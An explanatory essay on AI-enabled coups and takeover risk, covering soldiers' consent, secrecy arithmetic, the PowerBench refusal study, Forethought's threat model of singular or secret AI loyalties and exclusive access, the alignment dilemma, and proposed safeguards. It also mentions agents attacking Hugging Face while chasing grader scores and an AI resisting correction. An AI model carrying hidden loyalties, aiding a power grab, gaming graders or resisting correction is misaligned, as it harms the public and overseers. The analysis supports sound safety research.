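Coups show this dependence clearly, because the plotters have to win over people with weapons within hours. In *Seizing Power*, Singh argues that a coup succeeds when the rest of the army expects it to. He bases this theory on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on records of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats coups as coordination games. In such a game, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Singh rejects the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

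A single officer can hardly affect who wins a coup, so his guess about the outcome may matter more to him than his opinion of the government. Suppose he counts ending up on the losing side as a harm of 10, and committing treason by joining the plotters as a harm of 2, whoever wins. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, his expected harm is 10(1 − *p*) + 2 if he joins and 10*p* if he stays loyal, so he joins if *p* is above 60%. If he counted treason as a harm of 10, he would have no reason to join even a coup that was certain to succeed.

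Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, often by seizing a radio station. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that a broadcast reaches everyone at once, so each officer knows the others have heard it too. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes how a tenth of an army can win this way. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but none of them can safely ask whether the others do too.

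The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz thinks Singh overstates the importance of messages. She points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and still failed. A coup attempt in Ghana in 1967 collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Loyalty may have mattered more than expectations in these cases, though in Turkey President Erdoğan also appeared on television by video call, so the officers heard two rival claims.

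The consent that rulers need from soldiers may therefore amount to little more than a belief that the ruler will win, but it still checks their power. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle told soldiers in a broadcast not to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. His appeal would not have worked on drones that accepted only the generals' orders.

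Singh, writing about an apparent coup in Lesotho, said that armed actors matter most in the short term. But a new government soon needs civilians to run the country, and Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power after much of society stopped cooperating. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that capable AI and robots would end this dependence on civilians, and with it the elites' reason to support people who had lost their jobs.

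### A thousand soldiers or ten operators

Needing many people also makes it hard to keep an illegal order secret. Suppose a president plans to arrest the opposition's leaders before an election. The plan requires 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that the plan stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If ten operators could do the same job with machines, that chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

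| People who must know | Chance that somebody exposes the order |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

The secret would be as safe with 1,000 soldiers as with ten operators only if each soldier were about a hundred times less likely to talk than each operator. The president could also choose ten people far more carefully than a thousand.

But people's decisions are not really independent. If the soldiers all believe that the opposition is planning its own coup, perhaps none of them will talk. Many of history's worst crimes had thousands of willing participants, so this check works mainly against orders that a ruler's own staff find shocking.

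Rulers still depend on people to use force, and automation has not yet removed that check. Attack drones in Ukraine still need crews, so operating a thousand of them would take more people than the arrests do. The check weakens as one operator becomes able to direct many machines, which could happen well before robots can run a power station.

AI systems might themselves refuse improper orders. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models, half American and half Chinese, on requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3% of requests in which the user gained power without reducing anyone else's, and 24% of those in which the user took it from others. They refused 14% of power grabs against an individual and 41% of those against a whole society. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from about 1% to 35%.

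The models did at least treat taking power from a society as worse than taking it from a person. But the requests specified no method, and some ways of gaining power are legitimate, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds, so the ideal refusal rate isn't 100%. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once, whereas a ruler could keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 41% chance of refusal, a model would refuse five in a row only about 1% of the time. In practice the refusals would be correlated, but the ruler could also switch to a model that refuses less often.

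A soldier who refuses may warn other soldiers or a journalist. A model normally just declines, and nobody else hears about it.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors:

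- **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that leader above anyone else.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them. They could pass this loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much more capable AI than everyone else, and use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents.

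The three can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create secret loyalties that nobody else has the skill to detect.

The most direct route to a coup is for a head of state to give an illegal order to military AI whose designers never settled whether the law or the commander comes first. Someone outside the chain of command might also control the military's AI by hacking it or through loyalties secretly built into it. A company or an official with automated factories might secretly build a private force, but this looks the hardest route before 2036, because new factories attract attention and take years to build.

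A leader could also dismantle a democracy from within, as happened in Venezuela without AI. This would not require robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively. AI would also replace officials who might have resigned or leaked information.

Davidson points out on AXRP that a coup might need only 10% of the machines to be loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. This complicates a safeguard that he and his co-authors tentatively suggest, which is to bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave human soldiers to put down insurrections. Machines that follow the rule won't fire on citizens, but they also won't stop the machines that break it, so the safeguard works only if the country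 keeps enough human soldiers to stop them.

Their other safeguards fall into three groups. AI companies and governments should first set rules: AI must obey the law, must not help anyone insert secret loyalties, and must not serve a party's interests. Companies should then enforce these rules through training, monitoring, independent audits and security that holds even against their own chief executives. Finally, several institutions should share information about advanced AI and access to it, so that no small group has either to itself. Armies should buy from several developers, and no single person should command enough machines to stage a coup. An AI asked to help with a coup should alert independent bodies, much as a soldier could warn others.

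A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that no leader could remove all of the safeguards alone. For example, a government can't rewrite the terms on which a company supplies its AI. But it can switch to other suppliers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, so contract terms are a weak check unless every capable supplier insists on them.

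Fear of a coup might encourage a grab for power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum version of the report, worried that leaders might use the danger to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

### The dilemma of alignment

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI takeover by aligning AI with what its principals want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates a dilemma. AI far more capable than people may disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to dominate everyone else. Those people could not carry out a long plan with an AI that kept pursuing its own goals, so successful alignment removes an obstacle to misuse.

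One objection is that the second half of the dilemma depends on whom the AI is aligned with, because an AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help one group subjugate another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, but point out that the same techniques can align a system with almost anyone. For example, a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their method of training a model with feedback from AI would also make it easier to train harmful systems.

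Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might share its principals' goals well enough not to overthrow them, but not well enough to follow them into a conspiracy. It might also share the goals they have today but not go along if those goals change, which would make it less useful to a leader who turned tyrant. But an AI could also be obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse and still be dangerous by itself.

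A very capable AI might also resist misuse. Many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it or give it new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that whoever can correct a system can also redirect it. But an AI that resists bad principals will also resist good ones if it mistakes them for bad.

They conclude that the conflict is likely with several current techniques but not inevitable, and that it is no reason to abandon alignment. As an invented example, suppose alignment cuts the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of human takeover from 1% to 5%. The total chance of takeover falls from 11% to 7%, so alignment is worthwhile unless human takeover would be more than twice as bad as AI takeover.

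### Which takeover would be worse

Some writers think human power is the only danger worth worrying about. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, the media scholar Joseph Jones argues that companies already use AI to spy on people and manipulate them for profit. This doesn't rule out AI takeover, since both dangers could be real. Among the podcast guests that Koçak and colleagues studied, eight held that the risk comes from human misuse rather than from AI acting by itself, while seven warned that concentrated AI power would let a few people control whole populations.

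Carvalho writes that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon", because a ruling class that no longer needed workers might see no reason for them to exist. He calls this an unlikely extreme.

Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note that leans toward the view in its title. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely. He adds that a human ruler might be vengeful or sadistic, and might make terrible mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid.

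The fair comparison is between a person who would actually seize power and an AI that would, and Davidson expects both to be worse than average. People who want to rule the world are probably unusually ruthless. If an AI seizes power, its training has failed, and since nobody knows much about what future AI will value, it could be far worse than any person. But Davidson thinks the training may have failed only in part, leaving an AI that won't obey but still cares about broadly good things.

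His case looked stronger when he made it in January 2025. He based it on the kindness of the chatbots of the time, but warned that later systems would get more of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were strongly driven by how a grader would score them. Their behavior was not cruel, but it is poor evidence that an AI in power would look after people.

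Several readers of the forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagreed with him. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out and most people want something from other people, even if only fear. Tyranny, unlike extinction, also leaves some chance that things will improve later. Another replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them. A ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might kill nearly everyone without hating them, for the same reason an indifferent AI might.

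The chance of recovery seems the best reason to prefer the human tyrant, but it depends on the tyrant still needing people. Past dictators eventually died, and their successors had to win the support of generals and officials, which gave a country a chance to change course. Forethought warns that AI could preserve a coup leader's goals indefinitely. A tyrant in 2030 would still rely on people to run the power stations, so his rule would probably be far better than extinction. The difference would be much smaller if robots could do everything.

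### One ruler or many rivals

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* assumes that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat any opposition. On that assumption, if the head of an American government project refused to hand over the system, neither the president nor Congress could make him. Democracy would survive only if he allowed it, so it would make little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the system first.

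The essay allows for two ways to avoid this outcome. AI might improve slowly and stay so widely distributed that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Alternatively, the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse any order to end it. Developers would then have to make it resist correction on that point, so they could not fix a mistake in how it understood democracy.

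A commenter found "strong default" too strong. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, which makes a monopoly less likely. Overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States govern Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan as it wished. People inside the project might leak or sabotage the plan, and its data centres would still need electricity and staff from the surrounding country. These are good replies for the next ten years, and the point about data centres repeats the dependence argument. They are much weaker against an AI with its own robots and factories, which the commenter thought was 5 to 15 years away.

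Competition among many rivals also may not last. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes a large one, even when everyone follows the same growth path. For example, if an economy doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on, a country one year ahead of its rival is 19% larger when it completes its first doubling. It is twice as large after its third doubling and almost five times as large after its fifth, nine months later. With steady growth, its lead would have stayed at 19%.

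Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks people can still choose to disperse this power. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he argues that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including governments, AI companies and the AI itself. He compares today's giant data centres to the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Hobbyists who distrusted those machines helped create the personal computer, which gave ordinary people computing power.

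Barak admits that the comparison is imperfect, because computers became smaller while the most capable AI keeps needing more chips and electricity. He thinks power could concentrate by default, but that laws and institutions can prevent this if people design AI from the start to disperse power. He doubts that anyone could centralise power to get through a dangerous period and then give it back, since revolutions that try this often end in dictatorship. He also warns that governments have long used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away people's freedom. He thinks even a kind and well-aligned AI should not rule, because its good character is no substitute for a democratic process.

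He gives good reasons for dispersal but says little about how to achieve it or how far it should go. If everyone had an AI that could design viruses, one terrorist might cause a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. Davidson and his co-authors suggest basing access to AI on what it can do. The public could have most capabilities, including help with strategy. Several government bodies would oversee weapons design, and those who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first.

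### Safeguards against both

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce one kind of takeover risk without increasing the other. They think laws and institutions are more likely to achieve this than technical work on alignment. The table shows whether each of the main proposals meets their definition.

| Safeguard | Against AI takeover | Against human takeover |
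|---|---|---|
| Slowing the race between developers | Helps: more time for testing | Helps: fewer rushed military systems |
| Independent audits of models and training data | Helps: may find hidden goals | Helps: may find secret loyalties |
| Military AI from several developers | Helps if their faults differ | Helps: no single developer controls it all |
| Training AI to accept any correction | Helps | Harms: whoever corrects it can misuse it |
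| Training AI to refuse illegal orders, even from its owners | Harms if it also resists repair | Helps |
| One national AI project | May help: less racing, better security | Harms: one group has the best AI |
| Publishing powerful models for anyone to run | Mostly harms, though it aids safety research | Mixed: weakens monopolies but arms more people |

A single national project is the hardest case because it would end a race that is one of the main causes of careless development. Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government starts one anyway, courts, legislators and preferably allies should oversee it, and several companies should be able to sell what it produces.

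The conflict over correction looks easier to reduce, because an AI can accept correction without accepting it from one person acting alone. A government could require many people to approve any major change to its military AI, or any order to a large force of machines. If fifty people had to approve, and each had a 1% chance of exposing an illegal order, the chance of exposure would be about 39%, compared with 10% for ten operators. Any of the fifty could also refuse to approve the order. But approval by fifty people takes time, so an army that feared a surprise attack would want an exception for emergencies, and a president planning a coup would ask for the same exception.
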